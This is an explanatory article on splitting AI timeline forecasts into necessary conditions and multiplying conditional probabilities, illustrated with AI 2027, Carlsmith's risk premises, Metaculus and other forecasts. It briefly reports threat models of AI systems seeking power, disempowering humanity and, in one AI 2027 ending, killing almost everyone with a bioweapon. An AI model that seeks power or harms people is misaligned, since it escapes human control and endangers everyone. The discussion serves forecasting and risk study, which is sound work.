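# Splitting AI Timeline Forecasts into the Conditions They Require

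## What it means to split a forecast into conditions

An AI timeline forecast is a claim about when AI will reach some level of ability, or when companies or governments will take some step in response. The public usually sees it as a single date or percentage. That number depends on many separate things that would all have to happen, and two people who disagree about the number often cannot tell which of those things they disagree about. Splitting the forecast means listing these conditions, giving each one a probability, and multiplying the probabilities.

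Take the forecast that by the end of 2030 a leading AI company will write all its software without human programmers. That event is the milestone. Someone might rewrite it as three conditions, each with the same deadline:

- A (ability): AI systems exist that can do all of the company's programming, with no human checking the work.
- B (capacity): the company has enough computing power to hand all its programming to such systems, at a price it will pay.
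- C (freedom): no law, customer contract or security scare obliges the company to keep human programmers anyway.

Suppose a forecast requires three conditions, A, B and C. In this invented example, a forecaster gives A a 60% chance, B an 80% chance if A happens, and C a 50% chance if A and B both happen. She should then put the joint probability, the chance that all three conditions are met, at 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.24, or about one in four, even though none of her estimates is below 50%.

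### The chain rule

The multiplication follows a standard result in probability theory, the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P(A) is the unconditional chance, judged from today, that the ability exists by the end of 2030. For P(B given A), the forecaster considers only futures in which the ability exists and judges how often the company has the computing power. For P(C given A and B), she considers only futures with both the ability and the computing power and judges how often the company is then free to act. The rule holds exactly for any events, whether or not they are independent, provided that each later figure is a conditional probability.

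That proviso is easy to break. Asked about C on its own, the forecaster might say 70%, since few laws today stop a company from using AI to write code. But if AI could do all programming cheaply, unions, legislators and security officials would have reason to intervene, so her conditional figure was only 50%. If she had mistakenly used 70%, the product would have been 34%. Conditioning can also raise a probability. The ten-condition estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) assumes that a world on course for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's world does, but would also run a higher risk of war.

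The conditions can be listed in whatever order is convenient, because the chain rule gives the same total whichever comes first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow the order to be either chronological or purely conceptual. Some orders lead to questions that are harder to answer, however. It is much easier to estimate how likely a company is to be free to use a programming AI that already exists than how likely the AI is to exist given that nobody has outlawed its use.

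A conjunction, two things both being true, cannot be more probable than either of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability. It holds because every future containing A and B is also a future containing A. Adding a condition therefore cannot raise a forecast's probability, and several conditions can lower it quickly. Seven conditions at 90% each, multiplied together, leave 48%. People do not reliably follow this law when they judge by intuition because, as Tversky and Kahneman point out, a conjunction can be more representative than one of its parts. A detailed account of 2030 may well feel more believable than the bare claim inside it.

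### Necessary conditions, and enough of them

The product equals the probability of the milestone only if each condition is necessary, meaning the milestone cannot happen without it, and the conditions are jointly sufficient, meaning the milestone does happen once all of them hold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders state the same requirement, that the events must be "necessary, and cumulatively sufficient".

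Strictly, condition A in the programming example is not quite necessary, and the three conditions together are not quite sufficient. A company in a hurry might dismiss its programmers while the AI still needed checking, and accept the bugs. It would then reach the milestone without A. All three conditions might also hold without the milestone being reached, because cautious managers kept their programmers on or because the AI became good enough only in December 2030, too late for the changeover.

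These faults bias the product in opposite directions. If the conditions are jointly sufficient but some are unnecessary, the product is a lower bound, because it leaves out futures in which the milestone is reached another way. If every condition is necessary but the list is incomplete, the product is an upper bound, because it counts futures in which an unlisted obstacle prevents the milestone. A list with both faults gives no bound, which is a good reason to reword the conditions before arguing about the percentages.

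A well-known list of the first sort is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which estimates the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The first four of its six premises run as follows, each conditional on those before it:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands what power would bring it | 65% | 65% |
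| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |

Carlsmith says that estimates built on these premises are lower bounds, because the catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second premise describes. He also asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative, and in a note added in May 2022 he put his overall estimate above 10%. He recognizes the risk of what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability. But he also warns that using very few premises,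 or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions the conclusion requires.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive events

The programming milestone is a conjunctive event, which means that all of its conditions must be met. A disjunctive event can happen by any one of several routes. Suppose a rival could match the leading company's best model within a year either through its own research, with a probability of 10%, or by stealing the model, with a probability of 20%. If the two are independent, so that success in one doesn't change the chance of success in the other, the probability that both fail is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The rival therefore has a 28% chance of catching up. Adding the two probabilities gives 30%, which double-counts the 2% of cases in which both attempts succeed.

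The total changes if the routes are not independent. If the research succeeded only in futures where the theft did too, the total would be 20%, and if the two never succeeded together, it would be 30%. In both cases the total is at least as high as the chance of the likelier route alone. Extra routes can raise the total, much as extra conditions can lower it. For example, seven independent routes at 10% each give a total of 52%.

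The same subject can be modeled either way. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Carlsmith's six premises with the work of Nate Soares, who models the risk from advanced AI as a set of conditions any one of which could bring catastrophe. The page describes both as simplifications, since a real event may require two conditions together or a third alone. A list of required conditions can include some alternative routes if its author words the conditions broadly. Condition A in the programming example covers both larger versions of today's systems and an entirely new design, so its probability includes both routes.

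The failure of a conjunctive event is a disjunctive event, so the programming milestone fails if any condition fails. The forecaster's figures for each condition show how the 76% chance of failure divides into parts, which the 24% chance of success alone would not show. In 40% of futures the ability never arrives. In another 12% it arrives but the company lacks the computing power (0.60 × 0.20), and in the remaining 24% the company has both but something still obliges it to keep its programmers (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50).

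### Scenarios, extrapolations and simulation models

Writing about AI timelines mixes lists of conditions with three other useful things. Of these, a narrative scenario is the easiest to mistake for a forecast. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future, and distinguishes it from a prediction because it has no assigned likelihood. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) likewise contains five stories about AI in 2030, with no estimate of how likely any of them is. To develop the original set in 2023, the office took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which makes 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative; probability was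 not a criterion.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows how easily readers assume a likelihood that a scenario leaves out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 while the scenario was being written. The story stayed in 2027 because that was still his modal year. The median is the date by which he thought the event was 50% likely to have happened. The modal year is the single most likely year, and it may hold only a modest share of the probability. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared its old modal year with the output of a new model run at median settings, as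 though both were the same kind of forecast made at different times.

A plain trend extrapolation continues a rising line without stating what would keep it rising. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) gives the example of leading AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The arithmetic is right (a 5,000-fold rise takes about six years), but the date depends on the unstated condition that the growth rate holds. The update also describes extrapolating the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. It notes that the simple version of this extrapolation leaves out possible shortages of chips, investment or energy, which could slow the trend, and AI that speeds up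 AI research, which could make it rise faster.

A simulation model is an attempt to express such forces as equations. Modellers choose ranges for the parameters, draw values from those ranges many times (a Monte Carlo simulation), and record when each run reaches the milestone. This handles feedback and gradual change far better than a list of yes-or-no conditions can, but the result is only as good as the parameters, and the *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* describes many of its own as intuitive guesses. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures model and 8 in its own. It reports that one of the 33, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, could move the date of an Automated Coder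 (roughly, AI able to take over an AI company's coding) from 2028 to 2049.

An author's forecast can differ from the output of their own model. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland, one of its authors, set his own median later, at mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for data shortages that it left out.

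A scenario is still a good source of candidate conditions, and an extrapolation can inform the probability of one of them. A model can provide the probability more directly, as the share of runs that meet the condition by the deadline. An Automated Coder is close to condition A in the programming example, so Lifland's unadjusted median of late 2030 would put A at about 50%, and his adjusted median would put it lower. Replacing the invented 60% with 50% lowers the joint probability from 24% to 20%.

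### What the method is for

One use of a split forecast is to test an optimistic date, meaning one that puts the milestone soon, whether or not anyone would welcome it. Suppose an executive puts the programming milestone at 50%. Treating C as certain raises the forecaster's total only to 48%, so the executive must also rate A or B higher than the forecaster does, and the two can argue about that specific difference. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to replace the paper's estimates with their own for much the same reason.

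The other use is to find out what a plan depends on. A college that closes its programming course because of the 2030 forecast is relying on all three conditions. If a 2028 law required human programmers to review any code used in banking, C might fail while A and B stayed on track, and the college would then have reason to reopen the course. The Government Office for Science recommends testing policies against whole imagined futures. With a list of conditions, a planner can instead suppose that a single condition fails and see how much of the plan still works. Carlsmith does this with his own concern, writing that he would be a lot less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his premises were false.

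## Fixing the milestone, the date and the assumptions

The conditions a forecast requires depend on how its milestone is defined. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for 2043, transformative AGI means AI that does nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less. That work includes nursing, plumbing and picking fruit, so their list of conditions has to include cheap, capable robots. A forecast that AI will take over AI research doesn't require such robots, because that research consists of writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and people can keep building and repairing the computers it runs on.

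A forecaster who used the longer list of conditions for the narrower milestone would get too low a probability. If she gave cheap robots a 50% chance, her probability for automated AI research would be half what it should be. She might also have the order of events backwards. 80,000 Hours argues in *Will we have AGI by 2030* (2026) that AI able to do AI research could bring breakthroughs in robotics. In that case, the robots would be a result of the milestone and should not be listed among its conditions.

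People use the word "timelines" for forecasts of many different milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until an AI system has a particular ability, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. An ability that exists only inside one company's data center reaches the first milestone but perhaps neither of the others.

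### Six milestones and their dates

The easiest to reach of the AI Futures Project's forecast milestones is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an AC as AI so good at coding that the leading company in the field would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A company with an AC could still keep its programmers because they and the AI did better together than either did alone. So AC may well arrive before the programming milestone of the previous section, which requires the company to do without human programmers altogether.

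A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also needs what the group calls research taste, the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A company with an SAR would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also gives each milestone a computing budget: 5% of the company's computing power for an AC and 1% for the research-taste part of an SAR. An SAR must also qualify as an AC, so its list of conditions includes every condition for an AC.

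Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists at almost every kind of mental work. In the model's test, the AI would have the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. The conditions for reaching this milestone therefore include enough computing power but not robots.

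*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) also excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, so falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the milestone. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that such a system exists, so the forecast also depends on the panel recognizing it. A footnote in the same post describes the milestone differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That wording sets a higher standard of skill but allows more exceptions, so anyone reusing the Institute's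 date should say which wording they mean.

Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts from the public, has two AGI questions, and both count a system only after someone has publicly announced it. An SAR that a company kept secret would therefore count for the AI Futures Project but not for Metaculus. The harder question requires a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that uses the same criteria. In this test, judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to expose it as a machine. The system must also have the robotic skill to assemble a scale-model car from written instructions. The easier question, on "weakly general" AI, requires no robotics. Its tests include an SAT mathematics paper and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

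The Metaculus estimates have moved little this year. In early 2026 the community expected weakly general AI in April 2028 (*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*), and in March it expected the harder milestone in September 2032 (*When will the first general AI system be devised*). By late July the site's list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032.

The latest dates for all six milestones, including those in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, are:

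| Milestone | Robots required? | Latest date | When given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | No | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) | August 2026 |
| SAR | No | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| TED-AI | No | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | No | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
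| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Yes | October 2032 | July 2026 |

The AC row is out of date. An SAR must also be an AC, so anyone who thinks an SAR is likely in 2027 must think an AC is at least as likely by the end of that year. Halstead and Lifland both signed the November forecast, so their August medians of 2029 and 2030 can no longer be their views. "Likely" is also too vague for a forecast that will be split into conditions. It means that the probability of an SAR in 2027 is above 50%, but the probabilities of the conditions could multiply to 55% or 85% and match the forecast either way.

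### Assumptions that come with the date

The Institute's median date of 2050 applies only if most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. Similarly, the experts' 25% by 2039 becomes 20%, and their 75% by 2065 becomes 60%. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

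The AI Futures dates assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. The group adopted this rule only in August 2026. Its members conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not been clear whether they were forecasting when the milestones would actually appear or when they would if work went as fast as technically feasible. Their supplementary notes implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, but some members had assumed there would be none. They settled on "as fast as is technically feasible" because they thought that forecast more informative than one that tried to allow for various levels of slowdown.

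A reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to put the possibility of a slowdown back in. Suppose a forecaster gives an SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks there is a 70% chance of no slowdown. These are invented figures. Her overall probability is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

P(SAR in 2027) = 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45

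Her forecast therefore drops from "likely" to slightly less likely than not, although her view of the technology has not changed. She includes the 3% because an SAR could still arrive in 2027 if a slowdown came too late or was too weak to stop it. If she had treated "no slowdown" as a required condition and multiplied, she would have got 42%.

Metaculus forecasters predict when a system will actually appear, so they should already have allowed for governments or companies slowing development. Anyone who starts from a Metaculus date and then multiplies by the chance of no slowdown counts that risk twice. With an AI Futures date, the more likely mistake is to leave the risk out. The assumption of no slowdown also needs a threshold for how large a deliberate slowdown must be to count. One company pausing a training run for two weeks is deliberate but hardly substantial. A chip shortage could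 delay everything for a year, but it wouldn't be deliberate.

Another difficulty with the 60% is that the AI Futures forecasts describe how fast AI would progress if nobody slowed it down, which may differ from how fast it progresses in the futures where nobody does. Governments and companies are more likely to slow AI down when an SAR looks close. Suppose the technology could produce an SAR in 2027 in 60% of futures, and that a slowdown happens in 40% of those but in only 15% of the rest. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but an SAR now arrives without a slowdown in only 36% of futures (0.60 × 0.60), and adding the same 3% brings the total to 39%. The forecaster therefore needs to estimate how likely a slowdown is given that an SAR is within reach.

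### How much of the spread comes from definitions

When the same people forecast two milestones, most of the difference between their dates should come from the definitions. On Metaculus that difference is about four years. It is much larger on the Institute's panel, whose experts gave a median of 2030 for AI that completes, with 80% success, software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. Their date for AGI was 20 years later. Quoting only one of these answers could make the same experts look bullish or sceptical.

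Some of a gap like this may come from wording alone. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a machine that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation, and no obvious obstacle explains the 69-year difference. Forecasts in the same survey also differed greatly depending on whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability.

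Definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Institute. TED-AI and the Institute's AGI both cover work that needs no robots, and both set the standard at or near the level of top professionals. The Institute's requirements on price, sale and agreement among panelists might add a few years. But the AI Futures authors gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the Institute's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. The no-slowdown assumption is not enough to close the gap either. Even if a slowdown made TED-AI before 2028 impossible, the chance of a slowdown would have to be 43% to reduce the lowest AI Futures figure from 35% to 20%. The two forecasts would then give the same probability, but for dates more than a decade apart.

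Part of the remaining difference comes from when people answered. The Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, and the AI Futures forecasters shortened their forecasts in November, mainly because of a new METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. The rest looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, which also exists among people who share a definition. Mowshowitz, writing after the METR report and using the group's term, puts an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". In August the three AI Futures forecasters had the same definition of AC and the same model, but their medians were still more than two years apart. Kokotajlo was 90% confident of an AC by April 2030, while Lifland was 90% confident of one only by October 2070.

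To make forecasts from well-known researchers comparable, FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* (2026) plots them under a single definition, that most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed and cost than humans. Its author concedes that this definition is a stretch for some of the forecasts. Everyone on the chart who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Different definitions alone would not explain why they all moved in the same direction, so they were probably responding to the same news.

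In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling only much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply. He writes that the length of task AI could handle with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam and the AI Futures authors could agree on the definition of an SAR and still disagree about when one will arrive. For them, a list of conditions is useful only if it includes one about how well benchmark results carry over to real work.

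### When a governance milestone has happened

Laws and agreements need the same care, because people often say that a government has "acted" when it has only promised to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers, among other things, the probability that a major government restricts the release of an AI model. Before listing the conditions for this event, a forecaster would have to decide whether a minister's speech is enough or whether a company must actually have held a model back.

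A hypothetical law requires outside inspectors to test the most capable AI models before release. The government announces it in March 2026, and the president signs it in October 2026. It enters into force in January 2028, and the inspectors finish their first test in September 2028. A forecaster asked whether the country would "have AI inspections by the end of 2026" would be right to say yes if the question meant announcement or signature, and no if it meant entry into force or verified operation.

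The probabilities can be just as far apart. Suppose that in April 2026, with the law announced but not signed, a forecaster estimates the probability that inspectors will be testing models by the end of 2028. She gives the president a 70% chance of signing the law by then. If the law is signed, she gives it an 80% chance of taking effect by the deadline, since a later legislature could postpone or repeal it. If it takes effect, she gives inspections a 50% chance of being under way by then, because the agency must still hire people who can test such models and the companies must let them in. Her estimate for inspections is therefore 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 28%. A newspaper could accurately report a 70% chance that the law will be signed, but a reader who took this as the chance of inspections would overestimate it by a factor of 2.5.

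Each stage needs evidence that an outsider could check. For signature and entry into force, the official text and its commencement date are usually enough. But a law can be in force before its main duties begin, so the forecaster should name the duty she cares about. Verified operation needs more evidence, such as a published test result or a release that inspectors delayed. The stages can also happen out of order. If companies let inspectors in voluntarily during 2027, before the law is in force, then entry into force is a necessary condition only for inspections that the law compels.

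The stage also matters to the SAR forecast, because a slowdown can affect an SAR in 2027 only if it starts in time. If a president signs a law in June 2027 that pauses AI training from January 2028, companies can legally continue training for the rest of 2027. The forecaster should keep her 60% unless she expects companies to stop early or, just as plausibly, to hurry to finish before the law takes effect.

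## Drawing a list of conditions out of a scenario

Once a forecaster has fixed her milestone and its date, she needs conditions to put on the list. A good place to look is a scenario in which the milestone happens, because its author has already had to imagine what comes first. But a scenario also contains characters, plot twists and exact dates, most of which make no difference to whether the milestone happens. She can sort through them in four steps:

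1. Mark every claim that could turn out to be false, including assumptions that the author never states.
2. Delete the claims that the milestone could do without. To test a claim, suppose it is false, let the rest of the story change to fit, and ask whether the milestone could still happen by its date.
3. Merge claims that stand or fall together, so that a single obstacle doesn't lower the product twice.
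4. Ask what else could stop the milestone. A story in which everything works rarely mentions the things that might have gone wrong.

Deleting claims takes the most care, because a claim that looks trivial may stand in for an important one. Suppose a company in the scenario builds its data center in Texas. The milestone requires a site with enough electricity, but the site doesn't have to be in Texas, so the forecaster should replace the claim with the broader one.

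### What *AI 2027* requires

*AI 2027* is about as long as a small book, so there is plenty to delete. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, summarizes its plot in an interview on episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The episode came out in August 2026, some time after it was recorded. In his summary, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating coding in early 2027, and China steals its model. The AI then improves itself until, by the end of the year, it is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. An employee leaks a memo about warning signs to the New York Times, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down a little, and things go better for humanity.

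If the milestone is superintelligence by the end of 2027, the list of conditions can omit the leak to the newspaper and everything that happens after 2027, including the biological weapon. It can also omit the AI's goals, because the AI becomes superintelligent in both endings, even though it has goals of its own in one and seems to share its makers' goals in the other.

The scenario could also reach superintelligence without OpenBrain as the only leading company. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors chose a single leader in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead. They kept it after other companies had caught up because changing it would have affected the whole story. He thinks that several evenly matched companies might race harder and would be less likely to leave one of them with too much power, but neither effect rules out superintelligence. A forecaster whose milestone was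 one company gaining control of the government would still have to list a single leader as a condition.

The theft is a less obvious case. OpenBrain could build superintelligence without it, but in the scenario the theft leaves China only a few months behind, which gives the committee a reason not to slow down. A close race between American companies could have the same effect, so the forecaster should replace the theft with the condition that nobody slows development enough to miss the date.

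With the plot gone, the claims about technology remain. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog post on the scenario's key assumptions, reduces them to four:

- AI must greatly speed up its own development.
- Its abilities must become well-rounded.
- It must learn almost everything inside the lab.
- People must build the first AI that can speed up research this much without much help from AI.

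For a deadline of the end of 2027, a forecaster should treat well-rounded ability and learning in the lab as one condition. AI's abilities are uneven. Second Thoughts notes that it beats the average radiologist at a range of image-reading tasks but can't yet do a radiologist's job. Lifland's answer is that large coding projects will teach AI judgment, such as noticing when it is on the wrong track, and that this judgment will carry over to other work. But some skills may still take years of practice in the world. The self-driving car company Waymo learned only after renting a San Francisco parking lot that its idle cars would honk at one another all night. An AI that became superhuman in every field by the end of 2027 would have had no time for that kind of practice, so it must have learned in the lab. A forecaster who gave each condition 40% and multiplied them would get 16%, when the right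 figure is close to 40%. With a deadline of 2040, AI could become well-rounded through practice in the world, so the forecast would no longer require learning in the lab.

It is harder to say how much AI must speed up its own development. By the end of the scenario, research moves 2,500 times faster than it would without AI. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might reach this speed by choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times more from each, avoiding bugs that would have wasted half of them, and running each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power (10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500). None of these factors is a necessary condition. With only a fivefold saving in computing power, research would still move 500 times faster, making a decade's progress in about a week. The milestone doesn't require the full 2,500-fold speedup either, because the AI reaches that speed only when it is already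 superintelligent.

The scenario requires AI to speed up research enough to finish the remaining work in time. The original forecast estimated how long each stage would take human researchers alone and divided that by the speed-up from AI. Lifland's example, which he gave from memory, was three years of human work done at five times the speed, or about seven months. At only twice human speed, the same stage would take 18 months, and a company that started in early 2027 would miss the date.

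Second Thoughts doubts that automated coding could deliver the fivefold speed-up. If AI did 80% of the work instantly, the other 20% would take as long as before, so the work could go at most five times faster. Research also depends on chips and data, so it would speed up by less than that. Lifland concedes a related mistake in the original model. It assumed that doubling the pace of research would double the pace of progress, but discoveries get harder to make as research advances.

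The newer AI Futures model allows for this with two quantities. β is the number of tenfold increases in accumulated research needed to make software ten times more efficient. M is the number of tenfold increases in research effort that the AI's better research taste provides after that gain. With a fixed stock of chips, each tenfold gain comes sooner than the last only if M is greater than β. If β is 2, for example, a tenfold gain takes a hundredfold increase in accumulated research, so the gain must make research effort more than a hundred times greater. Self-sustaining acceleration requires this, but the milestone might be reached without it, because extra chips could make up for a low M, or superintelligence might be close enough to reach before progress slowed.

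The remaining requirement, that people build the first such AI largely unaided, is the first half of Lifland's argument. He told AXRP that coding automation could come in 2026 or early 2027, and that AGI could follow within a year. He considers the two steps highly correlated, because early success at coding would suggest that the later stages also need less computing power than people feared. Even so, coding could be automated on schedule and superintelligence arrive years late. His median estimate of the time between them was two years, with an 80% chance of less than about ten. The forecaster should therefore keep both steps and judge the second only in futures where the first came early.

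Fourth, what else could stop it? Second Thoughts adds a fifth assumption, that basically everything goes right, with no missing breakthrough and no major geopolitical disruption. Surprises delay complicated projects more often than they speed them up. The original model included terms for unexpected delays, but nobody can be sure they were large enough. Taken literally, "everything goes right" would include all the other conditions, so the forecaster should limit it to obstacles that they leave out. Her list for superintelligence by the end of 2027 then has four entries:

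- People automate coding at a leading company by about early 2027.
- AI speeds up AI research enough to cover the remaining distance that year.
- AI's abilities spread to every kind of mental work in the same period.
- No deliberate slowdown, war, chip shortage or unforeseen technical problem causes a delay long enough to miss the date.

### Why the whole story is less likely than its central event

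Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, accepting a trade-off between the two. They tried to choose the most likely course for the timeline, government involvement and whether the AI shares human goals. For smaller matters, they had to pick something specific. As he remembers it, they gave the particular goals the AI adopts in the story only about a 10% or 20% chance.

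A few such details are enough to make the whole story very improbable. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by the end of 2027 a 20% chance. If it happens, she gives the Chinese theft a 20% chance, the leak to the New York Times 10% if the theft has happened, and the AI's exact goals 15% if both have. The chance of the full story is 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.0006, or about one in 1,700. The chance of superintelligence is still 20%, because nearly all of that comes from futures with no theft, no leak or an AI with different goals. A critic who shows that the leak is far-fetched casts doubt only on futures that include it. To lower the 20%, he would have to argue that a condition superintelligence requires is less likely to be met.

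Choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't make a story typical, either. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month. An author who always picks the more likely outcome will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. He thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few such events. So a forecaster working from a scenario can expect it to leave out shocks, including some that would prevent the milestone she is forecasting.

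She should also check where each number in the scenario came from. The authors finished much of their computing power forecast early and copied it into the scenario. They wrote most of their timelines and takeoff forecasts later, mainly to explain their reasoning, because moving the plot to 2028 or making the takeoff half as fast would have required a lot of rewriting. The scenario's computing power figures therefore come from a forecast but its date does not, so she should look for the probability of coding automation in the supplementary forecasts.

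### 80,000 Hours' case for AGI by 2030

The same steps work on an argument. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, updated its case for AGI by 2030 in October 2026, after progress in mathematics had outrun its author's expectations. By AGI it means AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. It names four drivers of recent progress:

- Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The computing power used for training has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms make it go three times further each year.
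- Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones.
- Longer thinking. GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute, and OpenAI's later model o1 for the equivalent of about an hour.
- Agent scaffolding, which is software that gives a model memory and tools so that it can carry out long tasks.

80,000 Hours expects all four drivers to continue until at least 2028, but no single one is necessary. Growth in pretraining has already slowed somewhat because companies found newer methods more effective, and AI kept improving. New drivers have also appeared every year or two, and 80,000 Hours expects at least one more by 2030. Treating the four drivers as separate conditions, at an invented 80% each, would give 41%, which is too low because progress doesn't require all of them. The condition should be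 that some mixture of methods keeps turning computing power and research into better AI. Computing power should be a separate condition, since pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking all use it, and a chip shortage would hold back all three.

Part of the case extrapolates the time horizon. In September 2026 the best models could do three-hour tasks on METR's tests with 80% reliability, and task length was doubling about every four months. A month's work (167 hours) is nearly six doublings away, so the trend would reach it in the second half of 2028. A year's work needs three to four more doublings, which would take until late 2029. 80,000 Hours says that AI able to do yearlong coding tasks would still fall slightly short of AGI, because it would handle only shorter projects in messier kinds of work. The article expresses confidence in the drivers through 2028, so AGI by 2030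 requires the trend to last at least a year longer, unless AI begins to speed up its own development.

In the article, 80,000 Hours expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow at some point between 2028 and 2032. Money is the most flexible limit it discusses. Large technology companies can afford a $10 billion training run, and although another hundredfold increase in scale would take trillions of dollars, AI could be earning that much by then. Chips are a tighter constraint. AI already takes about half the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. 80,000 Hours thinks chip output could grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by 56% a year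 (1.20 × 1.30 = 1.56), compared with recent growth of three- to fivefold a year.

Electricity could be a problem at about the same time. AI chips may use 4% of American electricity by 2028, and a tenfold increase would take that to 40%. Companies could pay two or three times the usual price, because power is a small part of their costs, but new power stations take years to build. Research staff have grown just as steeply. OpenAI, for example, went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. According to the article, such growth should last until the end of the decade and then slow as talented people run short.

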